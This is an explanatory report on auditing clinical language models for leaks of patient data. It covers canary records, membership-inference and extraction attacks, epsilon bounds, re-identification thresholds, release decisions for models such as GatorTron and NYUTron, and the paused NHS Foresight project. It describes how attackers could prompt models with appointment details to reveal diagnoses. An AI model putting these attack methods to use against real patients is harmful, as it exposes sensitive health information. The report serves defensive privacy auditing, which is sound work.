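Auditors can avoid much of this ambiguity by planting canaries, which are artificial records or random labels added to the training data. They also create extra canaries and leave them out of training for comparison. Medical knowledge doesn't help a model predict a random label, so a model that predicts the planted labels better than chance must have memorized something about them.

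Stibbe and colleagues trained a second version of their model after randomly adding the label A or B to the end of each patient's record. They then gave the model each record without its label and measured how strongly it favoured the correct one. For training patients, the AUROC rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best stage, while for other patients it stayed at about 0.50. The model had memorized some information about the labels, but too little to exploit. At the best stage, it gave either label a probability above 75% for only two of the 228,508 training patients, and that label was correct for only one of them.

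The same test scored almost perfectly on a model that the team had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients. Without this check, a clean result could just mean that the test doesn't work.

The choice of canary can greatly change how much leakage a test finds. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) made canaries by adding a one-token secret to ordinary pieces of text, then fine-tuned several general models on them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their attack on a small Qwen model detected 4.2% of the canaries when the secrets were chosen at random and 49.6% when the secrets appeared nowhere else in the training data. Developers who use only random canaries may therefore badly underestimate leakage.

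A token that appears nowhere else is an extreme case, though a rare surname or drug may come close. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use more natural canaries. They generate these with a language model that writes realistic text, using a setting that makes its word choices unusually random. A hospital could produce strange but readable discharge summaries this way, and reviewers could inspect them freely because they describe no real patient.

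Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on company emails. They planted 3,000 canaries, held out another 3,000, and measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each. When they trained a model with a very small amount of privacy noise, they found a worrying leak only with their own type of canary, not with any of the older types.

They also audited synthetic data by training a new model on 100,000 generated emails and attacking that model. Releasing only the emails leaked much less than releasing the original model, but the attack could still reconstruct parts of some canaries. A hospital that keeps its model private therefore shouldn't assume that its synthetic notes are safe to release.

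Canaries should also resemble the records whose risk the hospital wants to measure. Because clinicians copy text from note to note, some canaries should appear many times. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses email addresses and phone numbers as canaries at six levels of repetition.

How much a model memorizes depends on whether the information is in its input, as well as on how often it is repeated in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models to produce text containing secret codes. When the code was also in the input, the models learned to copy it and barely memorized it, even after many repetitions. When it was missing from the input, they could memorize it reliably. By this reasoning, a model that summarizes notes may memorize a diagnosis less than one that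 has to predict it, so each needs to be tested with its own canaries.

Other canaries in the same training run also affected the results. Codes that appeared twice showed clear signs of memorization when the data also contained codes repeated up to 64 times, but no clear signs when every code appeared twice. Codes planted late in training were also easier to detect. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low risk in one test setup is not enough evidence of low risk in another.

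Planting canaries can make a model less accurate. When Mitchell and colleagues planted ten copies of each canary, the canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, and the strangest ones made the model somewhat worse at predicting real emails. A hospital could plant fewer, or plant them only in the data for a second model trained in the same way. Stibbe and colleagues' second model predicted outcomes such as death and readmission about as well as the original, with an average AUROC of 0.815 compared with 0.817. But the hospital would then be testing a close copy rather than the model it plans to release.

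*Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) suggests a way to audit a model after training. Auditors use random strings that were already in the training data, such as shortened web addresses, and generate new strings of the same kind for comparison. In hospital notes, randomly assigned specimen numbers might serve this purpose.

### Why a failed attack sets no upper limit

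A successful attack shows that a model leaks at least a certain amount. If delta is 0, differential privacy limits the share of training records an attack can catch to e^ε times its false alarm rate. Auditors can turn this around:

ε ≥ ln(share of training records caught / false alarm rate)

If we ignore sampling error, Panda and colleagues' better canaries imply an epsilon of at least ln(49.6/1), or 3.9, while the random canaries imply at least 1.4 for the same kind of model. Both figures are lower bounds, because a stronger attack could reveal a higher epsilon. An attack that does no better than chance gives a lower bound of 0, which is true of every model.

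A differential privacy proof sets a maximum on how much any attack can reveal. Panda and colleagues also audited GPT-2 models trained with a proven epsilon of 4. Using their best canaries, they found that epsilon was at least about 1, so the true value is between about 1 and 4. With random canaries, the minimum was at most 0.13, which could have made the same training seem to leak almost nothing.

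The number of guesses also limits what an audit can show. Panda and colleagues' attack made 100 guesses. Even if all had been right, the audit could have shown with 99% confidence only that epsilon was at least 2.99. An audit is still useful alongside a proof, because a measured minimum for epsilon above the proven maximum would expose an error in the code or the calculation.

#### What no leaks among 1,000 patients means

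Suppose auditors attack 1,000 randomly chosen training patients and find no leaks. If the attack works on a share p of all training patients, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^1000. For p = 0.003, that is

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the attack works on less than about 0.3% of patients. In Ronaghi and colleagues' collection of 26,948 patients, that is about 80 people. If reviewers recognise only four out of five leaks, the limit rises to about 100 patients.

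A random sample is especially likely to miss exposed patients when there are only a few. If the attack works on only ten of the 26,948 patients, a sample of 1,000 has a 69% chance of including none of them. The auditors would have to test about 7,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one. When an attack is easy to automate, it makes sense to test every patient.

Small groups have the same problem. If auditors test 50 patients with a rare disease and find no leaks, the attack could still work on almost 6% of patients with that disease.

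All these limits apply only to the attack the auditors tried, with the prior information and number of attempts they used. Testing more patients narrows the uncertainty about that attack but gives no limit for a different one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call a clean audit necessary but often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods such as differentially private training.

### When to repeat the audit

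The hospital should audit the exact version it plans to release, because leakage can change during training. It should repeat the audit after any further fine-tuning on patient records, because the new records add new risks and the model may still reproduce what it memorized before. It should also repeat the audit after fine-tuning on public data, which can change how readily the model answers questions about patients.

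The hospital should repeat the audit if access to the model changes, even if the model stays the same. An audit of a query service that returns only text does not cover one that also returns word probabilities, let alone a downloadable model. The hospital should also repeat the audit if new users are likely to know more about its patients, such as an insurer with access to their claims.

The third reason is a new attack. To prepare for one, the hospital can keep the released version, the list of canaries and the comparison patients' records, and never train later versions on those patients' records. It can then try a new attack without retraining the model. Even if the weights are public, the hospital can use the results to work out which patients to warn.

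## How much leakage is acceptable?

An audit can show how much a model leaks, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. Health agencies have numerical limits for published tables and trial reports. For a trained model, a hospital has only qualitative standards: a "very small" risk under HIPAA's Expert Determination and an "insignificant" likelihood in the EDPB's opinion. Research from 2025 and 2026 offers ways to measure leakage from models but no agreed limit. Ronaghi and colleagues suggest that developers use audit results to guide deployment decisions, but they don't propose a cut-off. In August 2026, Tonekaboni and colleagues wrote that developers still need clear, testable criteria for when a leak requires action.

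### Limits for published health data

The European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine. Companies must anonymise the reports first, and the agency's 2018 guidance advises them to keep the risk of re-identification at or below 0.09.

To calculate the risk, a company counts the trial participants who share the same quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and country. Each participant's risk is 1 divided by the size of their group, so a group of 11 gives about 0.09 and a group of three gives 0.33. For public release, the agency advises using the highest risk of any participant. A single group of three therefore puts the whole report over the limit until the company makes the details vaguer, for example by replacing an age of 56 with "50 to 60".

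The European Medicines Agency took its 0.09 limit on re-identification risk from a 2015 report by the US Institute of Medicine and from earlier public releases of health data. It calls the limit conservative and lets companies choose another if they justify it. Health Canada encourages the same limit in *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019), partly because the European agency uses it.

One of the earlier precedents is a rule about tables. Since at least January 2009, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, has required researchers who use its data to agree never to publish a count below 11. According to CMS's *Manuscripts & Publications*, the rule covers counts of patients, admissions and discharges, and any percentage from which a reader could work out such a count. The rule is meant to keep researchers from releasing information that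 could identify individual beneficiaries, according to ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy*.

The 0.09 limit is the same convention expressed as a probability, since 1/11 is about 0.09. It did not come from a study of how much risk harms patients or how much they would accept. Other organisations have used minimum group sizes from 3 to 25, and more sensitive data have not always had stricter limits. For example, some guidance on HIV data used a minimum of 3, which allows a risk of 0.33.

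Many companies did not calculate the risk. The European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covers 29 early sets of reports on medicines that were neither generics nor treatments for rare diseases. The company described the risk in words such as "low" in 26 of them and calculated a number in only two. Companies are still asked for a "low or very low" risk on the form they now submit to both the European and Canadian agencies, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024).

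### Why these limits do not fit a model

The 0.09 limit applies to the risk that someone could link an unnamed record to a person. In many attacks on a model, the attacker already knows who the person is and wants to learn more about them. For example, a woman's former husband might know her name and appointment date and use the model to learn her diagnosis. The number of other patients who share her age and district doesn't make this any harder for him.

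A published report also stays the same however often people read it, while a model can give a new answer each time. Suppose one question has a 1% chance of producing a patient's diagnosis. That is well below 0.09, but if the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of ten contains the diagnosis is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 ≈ 0.096

After 100 questions, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 63%. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which may be hard if the model names a different disease each time. But he can compare how often each disease appears, or check the answers against something he already knows.

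The Medicare rule is similarly hard to apply to a model. It accounts for the risk that readers will combine figures. For example, if a table gives 50 patients for a hospital and 47 for all wards but one, readers can work out that the remaining ward had 3. A researcher can check a table for such combinations before publishing it, but nobody can check every combination of answers a model might give.

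Even for trial reports, the calculated risk depends on which people the company counts. Health Canada allows companies to count participants in that trial, participants in similar trials, or all patients in a region. If a 71-year-old man with a rare lymphoma is the only such person in his trial, his risk is 1. If similar trials include 20 such men, his risk is 0.05, which is within the limit. The lower figure makes sense only if the attacker doesn't know which trial he joined. A hospital releasing a model would also have to say whether it assumes the attacker knows the patient was treated there.

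The reasoning behind the limits applies to language models better than the numbers do. The European Medicines Agency asks companies to consider specific attackers: an organisation with a financial interest, journalists pursuing a well-known participant, academics who want to embarrass the data holder, and an acquaintance who recognises someone by chance. All four could use a published model. The agency also accepts a higher risk when contracts and security measures limit what recipients can do, because data released to everyone has no such protection.

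### Comparing measures for a model

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the notes of 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have been treated for alcohol dependence. Ten of those 1,000 have unusual histories. Whenever someone enters the appointment details of one of the ten, the model reveals the dependence. For everyone else, its answers about alcohol are no better than guesses. The table applies five measures to this model, using limits invented for the example.

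| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of generated text copied from the patient's notes | 3% | 5% | Pass |
| Training-attributable leakage (gain in AUROC over similar outsiders) | 0.005 | 0.02 | Pass |
| Patients with an identifiable disclosure | 10 | 0 | Fail |
| Attack success against the most exposed patient | 100% | 9% | Fail |
| Epsilon per patient | No guarantee | 1 | Fail |

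The training-attributable leakage is tiny because it is averaged over all 1,000 patients with alcohol dependence. The model ranks ten of them above everyone without the condition and ranks the other 990 at random, so its AUROC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The AUROC for similar patients outside the training data is 0.5, and a study with a few hundred patients could not detect a difference of 0.005.

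Whether the model meets the 0.09 limit depends on how the hospital applies it. The attack works on ten of 10,000 patients, or 0.1%, far below 9%. But the European agency's method uses the highest risk of any person, which here is 100%.

A model could exceed a limit on copied text without harming anyone if the copied text is standard wording. In Ronaghi and colleagues' tests, the copied passages that appeared in several patients' notes averaged 51 words, so raising the minimum length of a match would not reliably separate standard text from private text. The share of text copied is a useful, easily measured sign that a model has memorized its training data, but a poor limit for release.

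The number of patients with an identifiable disclosure is the measure closest to the harm a hospital wants to prevent, but it means little unless the hospital also states what the attacker already knew. The count should include only patients about whom the attacker learns something from the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues judge the severity of a disclosure by how much it adds to the attacker's prior knowledge.

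Training-attributable leakage helps show whether a disclosure came from training on the patient's record. If the model identifies alcohol dependence equally well in patients it never trained on, removing a patient's record from the training data would not protect her, and another medical model could probably make the same guess. A hospital that ignored this could withhold a model for making inferences that rely only on general medical knowledge. But the hospital should not base its decision on this measure alone, because it can miss the ten patients in the example.

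Measuring the attack's success against the most exposed patient would reveal the risk to those ten patients, but the highest of 10,000 noisy results may be high by chance. The auditors should therefore repeat the attack on the patients with the highest scores before relying on the result.

Epsilon is the only one of the five that limits attacks nobody has tried. It does not correspond to a fixed risk, though. Suppose a hospital wants to keep an attacker from becoming more than 9% sure that a patient was in the training data. If the attacker starts with a probability p and delta is 0, the largest epsilon that guarantees this is

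ε = ln[(0.09/0.91) ÷ (p/(1 − p))]

Epsilon can be as high as 2.3 if the attacker starts out 1% sure, but no higher than 0.63 if the attacker starts out 5% sure. If the attacker is already more than 9% sure, no epsilon is small enough. A hospital that adopts an epsilon of 1 is therefore still assuming something about what attackers know.

### Estimating the harm from a release

A hospital can also estimate how many disclosures a release would cause. For each diagnosis,

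expected harm = N × h × q × w

Here N is the number of training patients with the diagnosis, h is the chance that someone has the information needed to target a given patient and attacks the model with it, q is the chance that the model then reveals the diagnosis, and w is a weight for how sensitive the diagnosis is.

Suppose a hospital publishes the weights of a model trained on the identifiable notes of 25,000 patients, among whom abortion, HIV and depression are about as common as in Ronaghi and colleagues' collection. Suppose also that the needed information is the patient's appointment details, and that h is 1 in 1,000 over the years that people use the model.

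| Diagnosis | Patients (N) | Chance of disclosure (q) | Weight (w) | Expected disclosures | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 2,000 | 40% | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| HIV | 250 | 30% | 5 | 0.075 | 0.4 |
| Depression | 12,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The values of q are assumptions, but tests by Ronaghi and colleagues make them plausible for a model that leaks badly. When given appointment details, their model generated text about abortion for about 64 of the 101 training patients who had had one, and about HIV for roughly 49 of the 91 who had it. Some of those answers were wrong, so the chance of a true disclosure was lower. For depression, q is small because the condition appeared in the model's answers so often that they revealed little.

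The result depends mostly on h. If h is 1 in 100, the hospital should expect about 15 disclosures, and if it is 1 in 100,000, about 0.015. Both values are defensible, because nobody has counted how many ex-partners, relatives or clinic employees would try this. The other assumptions matter less. If the model always revealed abortion and HIV, expected disclosures would rise only from 1.5 to 2.9. Doubling the weights for these two diagnoses would raise the weighted harm from 5.0 to 9.4.

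Health Canada does not have to guess h for public releases. It multiplies the risk in the data by the risk from the context, but it assumes the context risk of a public release cannot be reduced, so only the risk in the data counts. For the model above, this amounts to setting h to 1, which gives a patient with HIV a risk of 0.30, more than three times the 0.09 limit. If h were 1 in 1,000, the same patient's risk would be 0.0003.

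A hospital can defend a low h for a query service with a few approved users who have no access to appointment records. A low h is much harder to defend for open weights, because the hospital can't limit who attacks the model or for how long.

A low expected number of disclosures can also include a small chance of a disaster. In the table, h could mean that a few unrelated people each attack someone they know. It could also mean a 1 in 1,000 chance that a criminal steals the clinic's whole appointment database and runs every patient through the model. The expected number of disclosures is 1.5 in both cases, but in the second there are most likely none, with a small chance of about 1,475 at once. A hospital should therefore estimate the worst plausible case separately.

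Attacks that need little information deserve special attention because anyone can automate them. Suppose an attacker tries every name and age on a public list of the patients, and the model reveals a diagnosis only 0.1% of the time. The three diagnoses in the table occur 14,250 times, so he would get about 14 true disclosures, almost ten times the total in the table. He would struggle to tell them from the model's wrong answers, but an audit of a few hundred patients could easily miss a leak this small. Tonekaboni and colleagues likewise want broader testing and stronger access controls for leaks that need no information about a particular patient.

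### Arguments over the limit

#### No identifiable disclosure

Some would say a hospital should never release a model that reveals any identifiable patient's information. A woman whose abortion becomes known to a violent partner gains nothing from the model's usefulness to other hospitals, and nobody can undo the disclosure. A limit of zero also makes it harder for a developer to argue that a few victims are acceptable. The EDPB's test, which covers every person in the training data, comes close to this view.

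The main objection to a limit of zero leakage is that no test can prove a model meets it. Hospitals also share de-identified records that carry a small remaining risk, and applying a zero limit to those records too would end much of the research that uses them. Like HIPAA's "actual knowledge" condition, a zero limit could also reward careless testing, because developers who test less thoroughly are less likely to find leakage.

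These objections are reasons not to demand zero risk, but they don't justify releasing a model that the hospital has found reveals a particular patient's diagnosis to someone who has that patient's appointment reminder. The hospital can identify the patient it would expose, and it can retrain the model or keep it private. A ban on releasing models with known disclosures is therefore workable, if hospitals must also meet a minimum standard of testing.

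#### A limit that depends on sensitivity and access

Others want stricter limits when information is more sensitive or access is wider. Regulators already set stricter limits for wider access. The law firm BLG (2025), describing Ontario's 2025 de-identification guidelines, stresses that organisations must assess re-identification risk in context, especially because so many releases are not public. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that testing, oversight and safeguards should match the risk of a particular model and setting, rather than follow fixed technical requirements. They point out that the law may treat two leaks alike when both reveal a protected type of information, even if one requires a stolen chart and the other only a general question.

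This approach would let a hospital share a model with five research groups without meeting the standard for a public download. It could also account for the model's benefit. Knolle and colleagues found that larger models exposed many more patients, and they recommend weighing carefully whether a developer needs the extra accuracy. Exposing more patients might be justifiable for a large gain in detecting sepsis but not for a small gain in predicting readmission.

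Its weakness is that a developer who wants to release a model can adjust the scale until the model passes, so a hospital should fix the scale before seeing the audit results. Sensitivity also varies between patients and over time. A depression diagnosis may matter little to a retired teacher but end a pilot's career, and a change in the law can turn a past abortion into evidence of a crime. For open weights, which it can't recall, the hospital should therefore rate each diagnosis at the highest sensitivity it could plausibly have in the coming years.

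#### Comparison with ordinary data breaches

A third approach is to compare the risk from a model with the risks patients already bear. In a 2010 survey, 19% of US healthcare organisations reported a data breach within a year, and in a 2012 survey 27% did. A thief who breaks into a hospital's servers gets whole charts with names attached, far more than most attacks on models produce. If a release adds one disclosure for every thousand that breaches cause, blocking it would barely improve patients' privacy and could deprive other hospitals of a useful tool.

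The comparison can help a hospital decide where to spend money on security. Securing badly protected servers will probably help patients more than another month of testing the model. But the comparison doesn't show that the added risk is acceptable, because the hospital chooses to publish, and the patients who bear the extra risk may get nothing in return. The survey figures also count organisations rather than patients, so they can't be compared directly with a patient's risk from a model.

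The two risks are also linked. A breach of an appointment system reveals names, dates and clinics, which may be fairly harmless by themselves, but the most successful attacks on Ronaghi and colleagues' model required these details. Frequent breaches are therefore a reason to set h higher in the estimate above, which weakens the case for publishing the model.

#### A formal guarantee

Under the fourth view, developers should have to meet a limit on epsilon instead of a limit on measured leakage. Knolle and colleagues regard differential privacy as the most promising protection because it covers every patient, however unusual. This matters because, according to theoretical work they cite, a model trained on many rare kinds of case may have to memorize individual examples to predict new ones well. If so, better engineering won't remove the conflict between accuracy and the privacy of patients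 with rare diseases.

Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable when a limit on epsilon replaces limits on measured leakage. Knolle and colleagues cite models that lost little accuracy under strong guarantees, but differentially private models trained on clinical notes have often done much worse, so requiring a small epsilon for every release would block some useful models. The case for this requirement is strongest for models released with open weights.

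The European Medicines Agency doubted that differential privacy would suit its trial reports, because everyone receives the same documents. That concern doesn't apply to a model trained with differential privacy, because the developer adds noise during training and can then give everyone the same weights.

### Who should set the limit?

The organisation that wants to release a model usually decides how much leakage is acceptable, sometimes with an expert it has hired. The organisation knows the data best, but it also gains from the release, while patients bear the risk.

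The rules for publishing clinical trial reports offer a partial remedy. The European Medicines Agency lets companies choose how to anonymise the data, but publishes each company's account of its method with the trial report. Since May 2025, companies have had to use a standard form for this account, according to the agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’*. Hospitals could use a similar form for models to report which attackers they considered, what limit they chose and why, and the results for the most exposed patients. Outsiders could then compare hospitals and challenge weak justifications.

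A regulator could set a minimum standard for all hospitals. This would stop them from competing to have the loosest limit and would give small hospitals a standard they couldn't develop themselves. But a number chosen too early could last for decades, as the count of 11 has, and developers might optimise their models to pass one test. The regulator could reduce these risks by first specifying what an attacker is assumed to know and the minimum amount of testing, then adding numerical limits as results accumulate.

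Patients have a strong claim to take part because the estimate above contains value judgements that technical knowledge can't settle. An engineer can measure q, but has no special authority to say that revealing an abortion is five times as bad as revealing depression. Patients may also think of attackers a hospital would overlook, such as a relative who handles the family's post. In many projects nobody has asked them. For example, Stanford's ethics board waived consent for the study by Ronaghi and colleagues, as such boards often do for research on large collections of records.

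Few patients can judge an epsilon or an AUROC, but they don't need to if the hospital describes the choice in terms of people. It could tell them that, of 10,000 patients, about ten could have their alcohol dependence revealed to someone who knows their appointment details, and that in return other hospitals would get a better tool for planning discharges.

A more serious objection is that a panel of typical patients might accept a risk that falls almost entirely on others. Knolle and colleagues found that under-represented groups often face the highest risk. They warn of a vicious cycle in which these groups lose trust in medical AI, contribute less data, and become even less well represented. A panel should therefore include people with rare diseases and stigmatised conditions, and a majority vote should not be enough to override their objections to a risk they would mostly bear.

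## What have developers released, to whom, and under what controls?

Developers have made very different decisions about releasing models trained on similar records. The University of Florida lets anyone download GatorTron, which was trained on hospital notes, while NYU Langone has kept NYUTron in-house. Others share weights only with approved researchers, or train on synthetic notes so that they can publish the model. The terms attached to the records often explain these decisions better than any measurement of how much patient information a model leaks.

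### Models trained on real records

| Model | Patient records used | Who can get the weights | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron (University of Florida and Nvidia, 2022) | 82 billion words of the university's hospital notes | Anyone | The team removed Safe Harbor identifiers first |
| Me-LLaMA (Yale and partners, 2024) | Notes from the MIMIC databases | Credentialed researchers | The notes came with conditions that extend to models |
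| CLMBR-T-base (Stanford, 2023) | Coded records of 2.57 million patients | Researchers who apply and accept terms | Others could reproduce the results under an agreement |
| NYUTron (NYU Langone, 2023) | 7.25 million notes | Nobody outside | The notes are the hospital's working records |
| CoMET (Epic and partners, 2025) | Coded records of 118 million patients | Nobody outside at publication | Epic limits the database to contributing health systems |

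GatorTron's developers used their own university's notes, replaced the identifiers with labels, and could decide for themselves to publish the weights. Me-LLaMA's developers got MIMIC notes through PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. PhysioNet tells users to treat any model built on MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the notes. Access to Me-LLaMA is restricted, but anyone can download GatorTron, even though its training text also included about half a billion words from MIMIC-III.

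Restricting access to Me-LLaMA looks justified, because Li and colleagues later found that the model could continue many MIMIC-III notes word for word. For GatorTron, a BERT-family model, membership inference is probably a bigger concern than extraction.

Stanford's team released CLMBR-T-base along with the coded records of 6,739 patients so that researchers could compare models on the same tasks. Most earlier developers of such models had published neither weights nor data, so others could not check their results. NYUTron's team published code but no weights.

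Epic supplies records software to many US hospitals. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) introduced Epic's CoMET models, which were trained on 115 billion coded events.

Some researchers withhold both the records and the model. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) analyses a model of disease histories from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Its team releases only source code, analysis outputs and aggregate results screened for privacy. Anyone repeating the work from the beginning must apply to UK Biobank for the records.

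### Training on synthetic notes

A developer can also avoid training on real notes. In 2023 a team at the Korean university KAIST had GPT-3.5 turn published case reports into about 158,000 synthetic clinical notes. They trained a model called Asclepius on these notes and published the model, the notes and the code. For comparison, they trained a second version, Asclepius-R, on real discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and shared it only with credentialed researchers through PhysioNet. GPT-4 and medical professionals judged the two versions similar in quality.

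Asclepius is safe to publish mainly because its notes came from case reports. Any detail it repeats from one was already in a medical journal. But journals publish unusual cases, so the training data for a model built this way include few ordinary admissions for pneumonia.

To build GatorTronS, the University of Florida trained a text generator on real hospital notes, had it write about 20 billion words, and trained a new model on that text. The generator may have copied passages from patients' notes into the synthetic ones, and the new model may have memorized them. Stibbe and colleagues argue in their paper's title that synthetic record generators should be audited like language models. A developer who calls a model "synthetic" should therefore say whether they trained the generator on real patient notes.

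### Foresight

The most disputed project, Foresight, involved no outside release. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. It uses a patient's medical history to predict what will happen next, such as a heart attack or a hospital admission. The records covered admissions, diagnoses, medications and vaccinations from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

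Foresight is a small model that works with coded records rather than notes. It has 243 million parameters and took four days to train on eight processors, according to a slide presentation by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (*Foresight*, 2025). They planned to test how well it predicted about 1,500 diseases, both during 2023 and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection.

The team trained the model inside NHS England's secure research environment, and both the model and its predictions had to stay there. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model. Results could leave only after NHS staff had checked that no one could use them to identify a patient.

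#### The doctors' objection

The developers announced the project on 7 May 2025. On 29 May, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause it and to refer itself to the data protection regulator, the ICO. NHS England paused the project the same day.

The committee was concerned that the training data included records the NHS had collected from general practitioners (GPs), the UK's family doctors, for COVID-19 research. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association says in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) that GPs had not known anyone was using those records to train an AI model. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), stressed in a statement from the college (RCGP, 2025) that GPs are legally responsible for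 their patients' data and want to be sure that nobody uses it beyond its agreed scope.

#### NHS England's defence

NHS England replied that the researchers had worked under a data sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. Merron (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *NHS* that the agreement covered a programme of research on COVID-19 and heart disease. Each project in the programme needed approval from a board and the agreement of the board's NHS representative.

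The defence and the objection can both be true. The GP group gave its advice in June 2020 and July 2021, while the Foresight project began in 2023, according to a later complaint. The group had therefore advised on the programme without seeing the proposal to train a generative model. In a second answer, *Medical Records*, Merron (2025) confirmed that NHS England's independent data advisers had reviewed the agreement several times but not individual projects.

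The original announcement, NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), states that the model was restricted to COVID-related research. But most of the benefits it describes are much broader, such as reducing health inequalities and helping the NHS plan services. A GP who had agreed to share records for pandemic research could reasonably doubt that the model served the same purpose.

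#### The complaint to the regulator

On 6 July 2025 medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, sent its own complaint to the ICO. The group's main charge, set out in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), is that the project bypassed the reviews NHS England had promised for GP data. medConfidential blames both NHS England and Health Data Research UK (HDRUK), the research institute that led the programme.

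The complaint also disputes the claim that the training data contained no personal information. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but left the rest of each record unchanged. If a woman has had three children, the dates of her maternity care are almost certainly unique. Anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her history, because all her records were linked. This is a good argument that the data remained personal, although approved researchers working in a monitored environment would have had little opportunity to identify patients this way.

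In its complaint, medConfidential objects that the project had no plan for showing whether the model's weights contained personal data. It doesn't allege that the model leaked, and it accepts that the model was still in a locked folder under NHS England's control.

#### The position in late 2026

The ICO's investigation report does not appear to be public, and its findings are known mainly from the regulator's critics. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO found that NHS England, rather than Health Data Research UK, was legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The group also reports that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's rules. An entry in the ICO's log of information requests, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

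In June 2025, before the investigation ended, NHS England stopped letting the programme's board approve new projects and sent the pending ones to its independent advisers, who did not support most of them at first.

In August 2026 the researchers published a draft paper, which medConfidential quotes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). According to the quoted text, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to evaluate the predictions. They had not yet asked to take any of those results out of the environment when NHS England paused the project. According to medConfidential, the project was still paused in late 2026 and the researchers had not submitted it for fresh approval.

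The rules changed in February 2026. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* explains that the government has directed the organisation to share the pandemic GP records for wider research, but its *GP Data for Consented Research service* describes the new purpose as consented research by approved studies. The change doesn't solve the problem, because Foresight used the records of almost everyone in England without asking them individually.

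Nobody has reported that Foresight revealed a patient's record, but nobody has published an attack on it either, so the lack of a reported leak is not strong evidence that the model is safe. The case does show that a secure environment can control who uses a model without settling whether anyone had the right to train it.

### Checking a model before it leaves a secure environment

If the researchers had asked to export Foresight itself, NHS staff would have found it much harder to check than a table, because the model is about a gigabyte of numbers, at four bytes per parameter, that nobody can read. Two British projects have worked on this problem. GRAIMATTER produced guidelines in 2022, and SACRO followed in 2023 with software that helps staff check research outputs, including trained models.

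GRAIMATTER recommends that researchers tell the environment's staff at the start if they hope to export a model. The staff can then rule out unsuitable types, such as nearest-neighbour models, and make sure the team holds back some patients for comparison. The SACRO tools support a check that works roughly like this:

1. While researchers build the model, the software warns them about risky settings. In a decision tree, for example, one setting controls how few patients can share a final branch. A branch with a single patient can reveal that patient's outcome.
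2. When the researchers request release, the software checks whether they changed any of those settings after training.
3. The software attacks the model, using the training records and the held-back records. It tries membership inference, and it tries to work out a missing detail of a patient's record from the rest.
4. A member of staff reads the results and decides whether to release the model, ask for changes or refuse.

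The staff already hold the training data, which gives them an advantage over an outside auditor, and they can stop the release at the export check. But the developers of these tools concentrated on conventional prediction models, which are quick to train. The strongest membership attack on classifiers used 200 reference models, and training 200 copies of Foresight one after another on the same eight processors would take 800 days. A model trained on clinical notes would also need extraction tests.

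Some critics would rather researchers did not export such models at all. Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, calls privacy-preserving generative models for healthcare an unsolved problem and wants them to stay under NHS control. According to medConfidential, researchers should test a model inside the environment and take out only what they learn, for example that a drug works better for certain patients. People can check and challenge a finding like that.

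This works well for discovery but less well when the model itself is the useful product, because a hospital can't calculate a patient's risk from a published summary. The hospital would need either the model or a connection to the environment that holds it.

### A framework for choosing controls

Tonekaboni and colleagues offer a way to match controls to the kind of leak a model allows. They place each leak on two axes: the least information about a particular patient that someone needs to trigger it, and whether the model then reveals details that someone could link to a patient or details that identify the patient directly. Three examples in this table are adapted from theirs, and the one at the top right is hypothetical.

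| What the user starts with | The model reveals linkable details | The model reveals an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a particular patient | A general request for a brain scan returns a near-copy of a real patient's scan | A request for a sample note returns a real name and diagnosis |
| Details about a particular patient | A tissue slide reveals that its owner was in a cancer study | A half-written note prompts the model to add another patient's name |

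To use the framework, a developer first specifies who will have access and what they could plausibly know, then assigns each leak found in testing to a row. Public information doesn't automatically belong in the top row, because a patient's social media posts can be as distinctive as a medical document.

Leaks in the top row need the strongest access controls because anyone who can query the model can trigger them, even by accident. If triggering a leak requires a document that only hospital staff hold, restricting the model to a hospital without that document removes much of the risk. Leaks in the right-hand column need closer monitoring and a stronger response because the recipient doesn't have to investigate further.

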